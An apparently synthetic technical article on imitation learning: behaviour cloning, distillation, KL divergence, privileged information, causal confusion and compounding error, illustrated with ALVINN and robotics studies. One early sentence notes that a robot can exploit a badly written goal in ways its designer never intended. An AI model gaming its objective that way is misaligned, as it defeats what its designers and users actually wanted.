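# Learning from expert demonstrations: when expert data helps a learning agent and when it misleads

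## Experts, demonstrations and learners

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a skill from another agent that already has it. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call that other agent the expert. The expert can be a human operator, a hand-written control program, a neural network trained earlier, or several of these at once. It must be competent but need not be the best possible performer. A demonstration is a recording of the expert doing the task, usually as a series of pairs of a situation and the action the expert took in it.

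Engineers turn to experts because the alternatives often have drawbacks. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note that a robot can exploit a badly written goal in ways its designer never wanted, and that letting it explore freely may be expensive or unsafe. They add that trial and error may work better when practice is cheap, for instance because a good simulator exists, and that an inconsistent or mediocre expert may not produce the desired performance.

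### A van that follows a road

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van along a road. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that takes a 30 by 32 pixel camera image as input and has a row of 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

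The state is everything about the van's situation that affects what happens next, and the image shows only part of it. The action is the steering direction. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. The trained network is a policy. A rollout is a complete drive under a policy, and its horizon is the number of decisions in it. ALVINN could process 25 images a second, so a one-minute drive at that rate has a horizon of 1,500 decisions.

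Reward is a number that scores a single step. ALVINN had no reward, but a simple one would give 1 point for every step on the road and nothing after the van leaves it, which ends the drive. The return is the total reward over the rollout, so a clean minute scores 1,500 and a van that reaches the ditch after twenty seconds scores 500. The Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the van has drifted a metre to the right with 1,000 steps to go. If it steers left now, the policy completes the drive 98 times in 100 and otherwise crashes almost at once, so the Q-value is about 980. If it holds straight, the policy completes the drive only 60 times in 100, and the Q-value is about 600. Holding straight therefore lowers the expected return by about 380 points. On an empty straight road, the choice between two neighbouring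 steering directions might change it by less than one point.

Many formulas also discount the future by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At 25 steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward four seconds away counts for only 37% of its value, so a discount that looks mild can make a driving program quite short-sighted.

### Copying, trial and error, and distillation

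Behaviour cloning treats demonstrations as supervised learning, with the situation as input and the expert's action as the correct answer. The engineer collects recordings, chooses a form for the policy and a loss, and adjusts the policy until the loss is small. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action $a$ in state $s$. The loss for a state-action pair is 0.11 if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The method needs neither a reward nor any knowledge of how the van moves, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out. However, the loss counts a miss on the empty straight as much as a miss at the edge of the ditch. The method also assumes that the expert was right, an assumption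 that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes explicit. Because the loss covers only the situations in the recordings, a policy with low imitation error can still fail once it is in control, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, warns.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no expert. The learner tries actions, collects reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q$ for each state and action and corrects it after every step:

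$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r + \gamma \max Q' - Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $\max Q'$ is the best estimate in the next state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting, an estimate of 900 moves to 905 after a step that earns 1 point and leads to a state whose best estimate is 949. The learner acts at random a small fraction of the time, because otherwise it would never find out about the actions it currently rates low. Policy-gradient methods work on the policy directly and raise the probability of actions from rollouts with a high return. Both approaches need practice, often thousands or millions of steps according to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, and on a real road some of the random steering runs the car off the road.

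Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use a car at a crossroads to show how this differs from imitation. A demonstration records only that the expert turned right, whereas a teacher network supplies its whole distribution, say 80% right and 20% left, for the student to reproduce. One such label gives the student probabilities that a cloned policy could only estimate from many recorded turns at the same crossroads. A student that matches the 80/20 teacher perfectly still has a loss of 0.50, because the usual loss includes the teacher's own uncertainty, so a loss that levels off above zero does not by itself mean that training has failed.

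All of this carries over to language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Behaviour cloning on written example answers is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When a teacher model wrote the answers, SFT is also a crude form of distillation that works even if the teacher's owner releases its text but not its probabilities.

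Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained the first version of the network on 1,200 simulated road images rather than on human driving. Software labelled each image with the curve that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The network drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau compared its half hour of training with the many months his colleagues had spent tuning conventional vision software to a similar level. The half hour excluded rendering the road scenes, which by his later account took about six hours of computing. A later version learned while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes, and could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that competent drivers cannot write down how they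 trade speed against following distance or choice of lane, so their algorithm infers a reward from the demonstrations and then runs RL on it. This inverse reinforcement learning also requires a person to list the features that the reward may depend on, as *The Past and Present of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes. By 2022, copying demonstrations had become an opening stage in training language models to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and then used RL.

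### Whose data, and which way to compare

Data are on-policy when the learner's current policy produced them and off-policy otherwise. A recording of a human driver is off-policy for the network. Strictly, the network's own drives from before its latest update are off-policy too. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that such a drive was on-policy at the time and goes stale as training continues. They also distinguish "off-policy" from "offline", which describes learning from a fixed dataset. Q-learning can use off-policy data, but basic policy-gradient methods cannot, so they need new drives after each update.

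Off-policy data bring a risk of distribution mismatch, a difference between the situations in the expert's data and those the learner meets when it acts. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings don't show how to return from the edge. Pomerleau raised this problem before any human had trained the network. Pomerleau's later system dealt with it by shifting each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusting the driver's steering direction to match. Fourteen of every fifteen new training images therefore showed the van somewhere the driver had not put it. Without such a remedy, one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where further mistakes are more likely, which is called compounding error. The remedy worked because Pomerleau could calculate how both the view and the right action change when a van moves sideways,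 and few other tasks allow such a calculation.

Where the expert is a model, the engineer also has to choose how to compare two sets of probabilities. The standard measure is KL divergence, and its value depends on which set comes first. With $T(v)$ for the teacher's probability of option $v$ and $S(v)$ for the student's:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v T(v) \log \frac{T(v)}{S(v)} \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v S(v) \log \frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

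Put the van at a fork, with left and right as the two options.

| Teacher (left / right) | Student (left / right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the middle row, the student has nearly dropped the right-hand road, which the teacher takes half the time. Forward KL has tripled, and it grows without limit as the student's probability of going right falls from 1% towards zero. Reverse KL stays low and can never exceed 0.69 against this teacher. In the bottom row, the teacher almost never goes right, perhaps because a bridge is out, but the student does so half the time, and reverse KL is the larger of the two. Forward KL mainly penalizes a student for leaving out what the teacher does, while reverse KL mainly penalizes it for doing what the teacher avoids.

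The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student is too simple to match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose probabilities have two separate peaks and a student that can produce only one. Under forward KL, the student spreads across both peaks and puts considerable probability between them, which for a van at a fork would mean driving into the traffic island. Under reverse KL, the student covers only one of the peaks. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the same two tendencies in text generation.

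Behaviour cloning amounts to minimising forward KL on off-policy data, estimated from one recorded action at a time. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores text the student wrote, usually uses reverse KL. Pairing data source with KL direction in this way is a convention. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separately varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL and the learning rate when distilling 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on three reasoning tasks. Average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every combination with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

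### Kinds of expert

A human operator can demonstrate tasks that nobody knows how to program. The effort required varies enormously, from five minutes of driving for ALVINN to a screened team of 40 people for GPT-3. People are also inconsistent. Pomerleau found that the driver's momentary steering errors left bad examples in the training set, and replaced a third of each batch at random to keep those examples from accumulating. A person's body may also differ from the robot's, in which case the robot cannot carry out some of the demonstrated actions. Finally, people are available only for limited hours, so a method that needs their answers at every step of training is much harder to staff than one that needs an afternoon of recordings.

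A hand-tuned controller takes months of engineering to build, but a deterministic one then gives the same answer to the same input every time. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that algorithmic experts are often slow, use a lot of memory and are tied to particular cases, while a network trained to copy them produces an answer in a short, fixed time. They add that the network can handle larger problems than the original program could. This is plausible where the large problems resemble the small ones, but should be checked where they do not.

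A larger model can respond to any state the student reaches, including a half-finished answer with an error in it, and can assign a probability to every possible next token. Each response takes computing that, as Song and Zheng point out, could have been used to train the student more. Access to the larger model also varies. Comparing probabilities directly is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, so Piskorz and colleagues took each teacher and student from the same model family.

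The easiest expert to obtain is an earlier version of the learner, since it already exists. The learner gains little from imitating it unless someone selects its good attempts or gives a copy of the model extra information. In the self-distillation methods that Song and Zheng survey, one copy receives a worked solution or feedback, and its predictions become the training target for a copy without that information.

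### Which procedures are open

Three facts about a project mostly determine what is possible. The first is whether there are only recordings or the expert is queryable, meaning that it can say what it would do in any situation the learner reaches. The second is whether a reward exists. The third is whether the learner can act on its own without doing damage.

| What is available | Can the learner act safely? | Procedures open |
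|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | No | Behaviour cloning; SFT for a language model |
| Recordings, with the reward each attempt earned | No | Cloning only the best attempts, or giving better actions more weight |
| Recordings, no reward | Yes, or in a simulator | Inverse RL to infer a reward, then RL |
| A queryable expert | Yes, or with someone ready to take over | Expert corrections in the situations the learner reaches |
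| A teacher model with readable probabilities | Not required | Distillation on existing text |
| A teacher model with readable probabilities | Yes | On-policy distillation |
| A reward, no expert | Yes | RL alone |
| A reward and an expert | Yes | Cloning followed by RL, or both together |

More access never rules out a method that needs less. A team with an expert it can query, a reward and a simulator can still train an agent to imitate recorded demonstrations, and often should try that first because it takes few resources.

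The answers in the table can change. A simulator lets an unsafe learner act safely, but it helps only to the extent that it resembles the world. Pomerleau saw this limit when a network trained on synthetic roads with gentler bends than the test road became confused at a sharp curve. For a language model, acting usually means writing text that nobody has to use, so safety is rarely a concern until the model can send messages or run commands. A project that lacks a reward can sometimes pay to create one. Ouyang and colleagues had no formula for a good answer, so they paid contractors to rank the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts and trained a second network to predict the rankings. They used its predictions as the reward, which moved the project from the first row of the table to the last.

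## What the expert can see and the learner cannot

Before copying an expert, an engineer should check whether the learner receives the information the expert acted on. Without that information, imitation can fail no matter how many demonstrations there are. Even with it, the learner may depend on the wrong part, which is easy to miss because the learner still predicts the recorded actions very well.

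### Two doors and one prize

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the wrong one gives a reward of -10. The expert knows where the prize is and goes straight to it. The learner does not know, but it can look first, which reduces its reward by 1. Information that only the expert starts with, such as the prize's location, is called privileged information.

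In the recordings, the expert goes left about half the time and right the other half. These situations all look the same to the learner, so the policy with the lowest loss chooses each door with 50% probability. This policy copies the expert as well as the learner's observations allow, but its average return is 0. Looking first would earn 9 every time. The expert never needs to look, so no demonstration shows it, and more demonstrations would only lead the learner to the same even split. Asking the expert for corrections at the doors doesn't help either, because the expert always answers with a door and never with the action of looking.

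Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy that imitation produces in the student the imitation gap. They proved that an ideal clone averages over whatever it cannot see:

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \mid \text{the student observes } o\right]$$

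For each observation $o$, the clone's action probabilities are the average of the teacher's over all the states $s$ that look like $o$ to the student. This is harmless when the hidden information doesn't affect the teacher's action, but otherwise the average can be a policy that no sensible agent would choose. One of the paper's examples is a corridor with the goal at one end, where the teacher knows which end and walks there. With ten cells on either side of the start and a student that sees one cell ahead, the clone moves left or right with equal probability at every step until an end comes into view, and takes about 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there takes 19 on average.

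Even a small gap between what the teacher and the student can see may hurt the student's performance. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, Weihs and colleagues varied how far each could see. The cloned student was nearly optimal when both saw equally far, but much worse when the teacher saw slightly farther. A language-model teacher that is given the worked answer likewise has information its student lacks.

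The obvious remedy is to give the learner the missing input. If that is impossible, the engineer can withhold it from the expert. An expert who has to look before opening a door will demonstrate looking, and its clone earns 9. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, did this for driving in the CARLA simulator, where expert programs usually read the exact position and speed of every vehicle from the simulator while the student has only its sensors. They made the expert ignore pedestrians and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave wider margins when turning across oncoming traffic. With the same student network and the same amount of data, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 kilometres, although the expert's score did not change. On routes of about 150 metres, the student's score rose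 by only 1.4 points.

The expert also had the whole route, while the student had only one target point to aim for. Changing how the network used that point raised the score on the long routes to 40.7, and supplying three points instead of one raised it to 42.1. As a side effect, the car left its route more often because it no longer steered sharply back towards the target after drifting off.

When nobody can change the expert but a reward is available, the learner can limit imitation to the states where it works. ADVISOR, by Weihs and colleagues, trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation and measures the KL divergence $d$ between the teacher and this clone in each state. The imitation loss gets a weight of $w = e^{-\alpha d}$ and the RL loss gets $1 - w$. At the two doors $d$ is 0.69, so with $\alpha = 5$ the weight on imitation is 1/32, and the learner is nearly free to discover by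 trial and error that it should look. Once it has looked, a clone can match the expert, so $d$ falls towards zero and most of the weight shifts to imitation.

They tested this on a harsher door puzzle. One door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the student does not know. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the expert goes straight to the one that gives 2. Imitation averaged −0.59, RL alone 0, other mixtures of the two −0.17, and ADVISOR 1. Starting RL from a clone of the expert is worse than starting from scratch here, because the agent has to unlearn opening the other doors before it can find the code by chance. On a more realistic task, navigating to a point in a simulated home, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, against 79% for RL alone and 77% for imitation alone. When the task was to find an object, RL alone finished slightly ahead (32% against 30%), though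 after a tenth of the training ADVISOR's success rate was twice that of RL alone.

### When the missing information turns up later

If the prize instead stays behind the same door for 100 openings in a row, with no option to look, a sensible learner picks a door at random, switches if it was wrong, and averages 9.9 per opening. But in the recordings, the expert always opens the same door as last time. A clone that can see its own previous action may just learn to repeat it. That rule predicts 99.5% of the expert's actions but averages 0 per opening.

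Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) explain this failure in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* with a game of five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which lever is correct, but the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 96% of the time and each of the others 1%, and the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. The learner pulls lever 3 at random and gets negative feedback. The probability that lever 3 is correct should now be 6%, but an off-policy learner treats the pull as if the expert had made it. The expert is 96 times more likely to pull lever 3 when it is correct than when another lever is. This outweighs the negative feedback, so the learner's estimate rises to 86%. If it pulls lever 3 again and gets negative feedback again, the estimate rises to 99%. In the experiments,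 off-policy learners could get stuck on their first lever and still be right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls.

On-policy learning avoids the mistake because the training data include the learner's own bad pulls, labelled as the learner's. Swamy and colleagues proved that on-policy methods can eventually match the expert's average reward when the feedback reveals the hidden fact in time and early mistakes are recoverable. The result covers methods that query the expert, such as DAgger, and methods that only compare the learner's rollouts with the recordings. It does not cover the original two-door problem, where the learner gets one choice and finds out too late. To solve that problem, the learner needs a reward or an expert that looks before choosing.

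They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. Seeing its last five steps should help the learner work out that speed, but this extra information sharply lowered the return of behaviour cloning. DAgger had no such sharp drop. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for determining whether imitation is possible at all when expert and learner observe different things. The algorithm needs a diagram of what influences what.

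### The brake light

A learner can also go wrong when it observes all the relevant information. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the problem of hidden information from the problem of irrelevant inputs that the learner observes. The second is known as causal confusion, after de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019).

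The paper's example is a car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

1. A pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes. The light comes on immediately afterwards.
2. The stop fills many frames of the recording. At 25 frames a second, a three-second stop fills 75, and in all but the first the light is already on.
3. The network therefore gets a low loss by braking when the light is on. This is easier to learn than recognising pedestrians in all their variety.
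4. The rule also does well on held-out recordings, because the same driver made them and the light still goes with braking.
5. On the road, the clone controls the brake. The light stays off until the clone brakes, and the clone does not brake until the light is on.

When the dashboard is masked, the same network has to detect the pedestrian, and it drives well. An extra input can therefore lower performance if the learner comes to rely on a correlation that holds only while the expert is driving.

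To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in MountainCar, a simple hill-climbing car task; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games, where they printed the action on the screen as a small number. They used the same network and demonstrations with and without the extra input. With it, the clones needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the clone with the extra input had lower loss on held-out recordings but scored worse in the game. They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the game GTA V. A policy given the car's past path predicted the expert better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but covered 46% less distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

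In MountainCar, statistics on the recordings alone failed to identify the true causes of the expert's action. Every input was informative about the action, but almost none of that information remained once the previous state and action were known, because the current state follows exactly from them. A standard test would therefore indicate that nothing caused the action.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which inputs the policy should use. They train a single network with random subsets of its inputs masked, and tell it which inputs are masked, so that it learns a policy for every subset. They then run the policy with different masks, record the total reward of each run, and fit a linear regression to find which inputs raise or lower it. If no reward is available, they ask the expert how to act in the states where the masked policies disagree most.

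Tens of runs recovered most of the lost performance in MountainCar and Hopper. The version that used expert queries needed far fewer of them than DAgger, which took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to get similar rewards. On the Atari games, the method worked with runs that gave a reward but not with expert queries. It also needs inputs that each stand for one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with queries. A raw camera image is mixed in the same way, so they first had to compress the game screens into 30 to 50 separate factors.

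### Staying stopped and repeating oneself

The most common shortcuts involve the learner's own recent behaviour. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, describe the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so a clone that receives its own speed as input learns to stay stopped. It halts at a red light and does not set off again. The share of simulated drives that failed after at least eight seconds without any throttle rose with more training data. The best results in most conditions came from 10 hours of demonstrations rather than 50 or 100. Extra hours of ordinary driving mostly add examples of the dominant pattern.

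A partial remedy is to train the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it relies less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets. The gains were smaller in regular traffic (54% to 56%) and dense traffic (13% to 24%), and some cars still failed to start moving.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, study the same failure in policies that see several past observations, from which a network can infer the previous action. A policy that repeats the last action at a traffic light is wrong only in the frame where the light turns green. They call this the copycat problem and test for it by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's rollouts and once on the clone's. If the clone's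 actions are much easier to predict, it is probably copying itself. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six simulated robot tasks, with an error eight times smaller in Hopper, and the tasks with the largest differences tended to have the lowest rewards.

Their fix trains the network to discard information about the previous action, except what that action shares with the next one. One version had more than ten times the ordinary clone's prediction error on held-out Hopper data, but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). The full method earned 1,086, about the same as DAgger after 1,000 queries but well below the expert's 1,780. The improvement on camera images was not significant.

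### Is this just distribution mismatch?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that the brake light is a case of distribution mismatch made worse by feedback, because the learner's own action changes its next input, and that "causal confusion" is the wrong diagnosis. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the learner observes every relevant variable, so nothing is confounded in the statistical sense. Ordinary cloning would get the right answer with unlimited data covering all situations and a network able to represent the expert. Spencer and colleagues accept that truly hidden causes defeat cloning even with unlimited data.

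This argument seems right about the statistics, and some of the clones with the extra input did catch up given enough demonstrations, which supports it. It is less reassuring in practice, because "unlimited data covering all situations" must include recordings in which the light is on and the driver is not braking, and a normal driver in a working car produces almost none. For the same reason, Codevilla and colleagues' finding that more hours of demonstrations made inertia worse does not contradict the argument.

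The dispute matters mainly for the choice of remedy. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator is enough if the expert visits every kind of situation at least occasionally. The engineer can use it to see which situations the learner reaches, then give more weight to the existing demonstrations that resemble them. If the expert never visits some of those situations, someone has to ask the expert what to do in them.

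Recent robotics work still mostly describes the problem in causal terms, but looks for simple ways to block particular shortcuts. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. If a bowl always stood beside the cup, standard methods could learn to reach for the spot next to the bowl, and they failed when the bowl was gone. In *CIVIL*, teachers stick markers on the objects that matter and say aloud what they are doing, and training uses this information to filter the images. This reduced total teaching time in a user study, and the robot does not need the markers after training.

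Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a shortcut in robots that learn small corrections to a large pretrained model. The target for the correction is the operator's action minus the model's action. If the correction module receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly and must then learn the whole task from a handful of examples. They proved that the two learning problems are equivalent, so more data does not remove the shortcut. They therefore left that input out. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. The comparison is with the uncorrected robot, so the gain reflects the whole method, not just the missing input.

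### Checks to run

The first step is to list everything the expert used and mark which items the learner also receives, when, and how precisely. If the expert is a program, the list comes from reading its inputs. A human expert has to be asked, and may also have used sounds, memory or a wider field of view, which are easy to overlook.

If the missing inputs exist as data, one can train a second clone that receives them and compare the two clones' losses on held-out recordings. In the two-door example, the loss would be 0 with the missing input and 0.69 without it. A large difference shows that the hidden information matters, and the original clone is most likely to fail in the situations where the difference is largest.

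The next test is to mask the suspicious inputs and retrain. The most suspicious are those that the expert's own action changes, such as speed, indicator lights, the previous action, and the output of another controller. Blanking an input without retraining is a weaker test, because the network may fail only because it has never seen a blank. If masking an input worsens the predictions but improves the rollouts, the input is better left out.

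Action history needs the same comparison before it is removed. When Wen and colleagues hid the velocities in a running task, a clone given one frame scored −38 and a clone given two scored 820, because two frames together show how fast the robot is moving.

A final check is to rank several versions of the policy by prediction accuracy and again by return in rollouts, in a simulator if necessary. If the two rankings disagree, the ranking by return is the one to use. The rollouts should include starts that require a change of behaviour, such as a stationary car at a green light, and the runs in which nothing happens should be counted. Each version should also be trained several times, because Codevilla and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could change the success rate in traffic by as much as 42%.

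## Copying recorded demonstrations

Once the learner receives the inputs it needs, an engineer with recorded demonstrations can start with behaviour cloning. This often works, and when it fails, the usual cause is compounding error.

### The procedure

1. Record complete attempts by the expert, from the full range of starting situations that the learner will face.
2. Set some recordings aside for validation. Split them by whole demonstration and not by step, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and a network that has trained on one can easily predict the next.
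3. Choose what the policy outputs and whether it has a memory of earlier steps.
4. Train the policy to a low loss, saving a copy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals.
5. Run the checkpoints on the task, keep the one with the highest return, and measure that one again on fresh rollouts.

The choice of output matters most when the expert has several good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict a single steering angle with the least squared error will predict the average and hit the obstacle. A common remedy is a mixture output, which gives probabilities to several distinct actions. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues measured the difference in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), using Square, a simulated task in which a robot arm fits a square nut onto a rod.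 With demonstrations from six people, replacing the mixture with a single predicted action cut the success rate from 78% to 58%. With demonstrations from one person, the rate fell only from 84% to 82%.

Memory also helped. With one person's demonstrations, a network that carried information forward from earlier steps succeeded at Square 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a network without memory. On Transport, a longer task in which one arm hands a hammer to another, the success rates were 71% with memory and 17% without. However, Wen and colleagues found that a policy with memory can learn to repeat its own earlier actions, so training both versions is worthwhile.

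### How errors compound

Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of error at each step, and every step spent off the expert's course costs 1 point. If the clone never recovers, it is off course at step $t$ unless it has avoided an error $t$ times in a row, so its average cost over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right)$$

If it recovers immediately, each error costs a single point and the average cost is just $0.01\,T$.

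| Horizon | Average cost, no recovery | Average cost, immediate recovery | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 steps | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 steps | 37 | 1 | 100 |

If the clone can't recover from errors, it loses nearly four times as many points when the horizon doubles from 10 to 20 steps. It has twice as many chances to make an error, and each error affects about twice as many remaining steps on average. The growth slows on long tasks only because the clone can't lose more points than there are steps.

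Many tasks fall between these extremes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. The formula quoted in the paper corresponds to a case where a second error cancels the first, yet at a 1% error rate the program still gets about 29 of 100 items wrong.

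The last column of the table comes from a result by Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $\epsilon$ be the clone's average error rate per step in the situations that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Until its first error, the clone does what the expert would do, so it is in situations that the expert visits.
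2. The chance of at least one error in $T$ steps is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is $T\epsilon$.
3. A rollout that contains an error costs at most $T$ more than the expert's.

Multiplying the chance by the damage gives

$$\text{cost of clone} \le \text{cost of expert} + T^2 \epsilon$$

No better bound is possible without further assumptions. With $T = 10$ and an average error rate of 1%, all the errors could fall on the first step. The clone would then go wrong at the start in 10% of rollouts and lose all 10 points each time, even though it made no later errors. Its average loss would be exactly 1 point.

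The bound's weak point is its third step, which assumes that every error is as bad as possible. Ross and colleagues have a smaller bound for tasks where the expert could quickly repair any error, but it depends on the learner's error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and recordings of the expert don't provide that rate.

### Longer demonstrations also contain more data

The quadratic bound treats the error rate as given, but in practice the error rate depends on the amount of data, and a 100-step demonstration contains ten times as many examples as a 10-step one. For over a decade, many researchers took the bound as a reason to avoid plain cloning on long tasks.

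*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with its usual loss, the log loss. Summed over a demonstration, this loss equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose the expert's entire sequence of actions in those situations. Minimising it therefore fits complete rollouts, not just separate steps.

A simplified version of the argument shows why the horizon need not matter. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner picks from $N$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. If a candidate departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction $\delta$ of rollouts, the probability that it still matches all $n$ demonstrations is $(1-\delta)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\delta n}$. The probability that at least one candidate this bad matches them all is therefore at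 most $N e^{-\delta n}$. With 1,000 candidates and 100 demonstrations, this bound is 5% when $\delta$ is 0.099. So the engineer can be 95% confident that a policy that reproduces all 100 demonstrations will depart from the expert in fewer than 10% of rollouts, whether a rollout has ten steps or ten thousand.

The loss from a departure still depends on how the task awards points. If the only reward is 1 point for finishing, a departure loses at most 1 point, whatever the horizon. If every step earns a point, a departure can lose $T$ points, so the loss grows linearly with the horizon, not quadratically.

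The guarantee depends mainly on two assumptions. One is realizability, meaning that the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's. Without it, there may be no candidate that matches the demonstrations. The other is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, so data from each step helps to train the policy for all the others. If the learner instead picked a separate policy for each of 100 steps, with 1,000 candidates each time, there would be $1{,}000^{100}$ combinations, and the same guarantee would take 70 times as many demonstrations. If every step also earned a point, the quadratic growth would return.

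This is compatible with the 37-point loss in the table. Suppose a given number of 10-step demonstrations lowers the clone's error rate to 1%, and the same number of 100-step demonstrations lowers it to 0.1%. If it can't recover from errors, the clone loses 0.5 of 10 points in the short task and 4.9 of 100 in the long one, about 5% in both.

Foster, Block and Misra also cloned trained experts on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on an Atari game, and varied the length of the task. With the same number of demonstrations, the clones did not get worse as the task got longer.

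The result does not cover a learner that lacks the expert's inputs or whose network is too simple to represent the expert, because realizability fails in both cases. It compares the clone only with the expert, so a clone of a poor expert can satisfy it and still be poor. Its data requirement is measured in demonstrations, not hours, and a task ten times as long normally takes the expert ten times as long to record. The argument also depends on the clone matching the expert's actions exactly, which is reasonable for a joystick with a few positions or for the next token of a text, but not for a steering angle.

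### Continuous actions

Both results above count any mismatch with the expert's action as an error, even if the expert steers 3.20 degrees and the clone steers 3.21. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that, for one simple family of experts, $n$ examples are enough to predict the action to within about $1/n$, but the worst-case probability of not matching it exactly remains 100%. A bound that counts errors is then useless, and the clone's performance depends on whether the small differences grow.

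A clone's errors can compound even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially with time, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems that are stable both when left alone and when the expert is in control, yet the clone's error in operation is larger than its error on the recordings by a factor that grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

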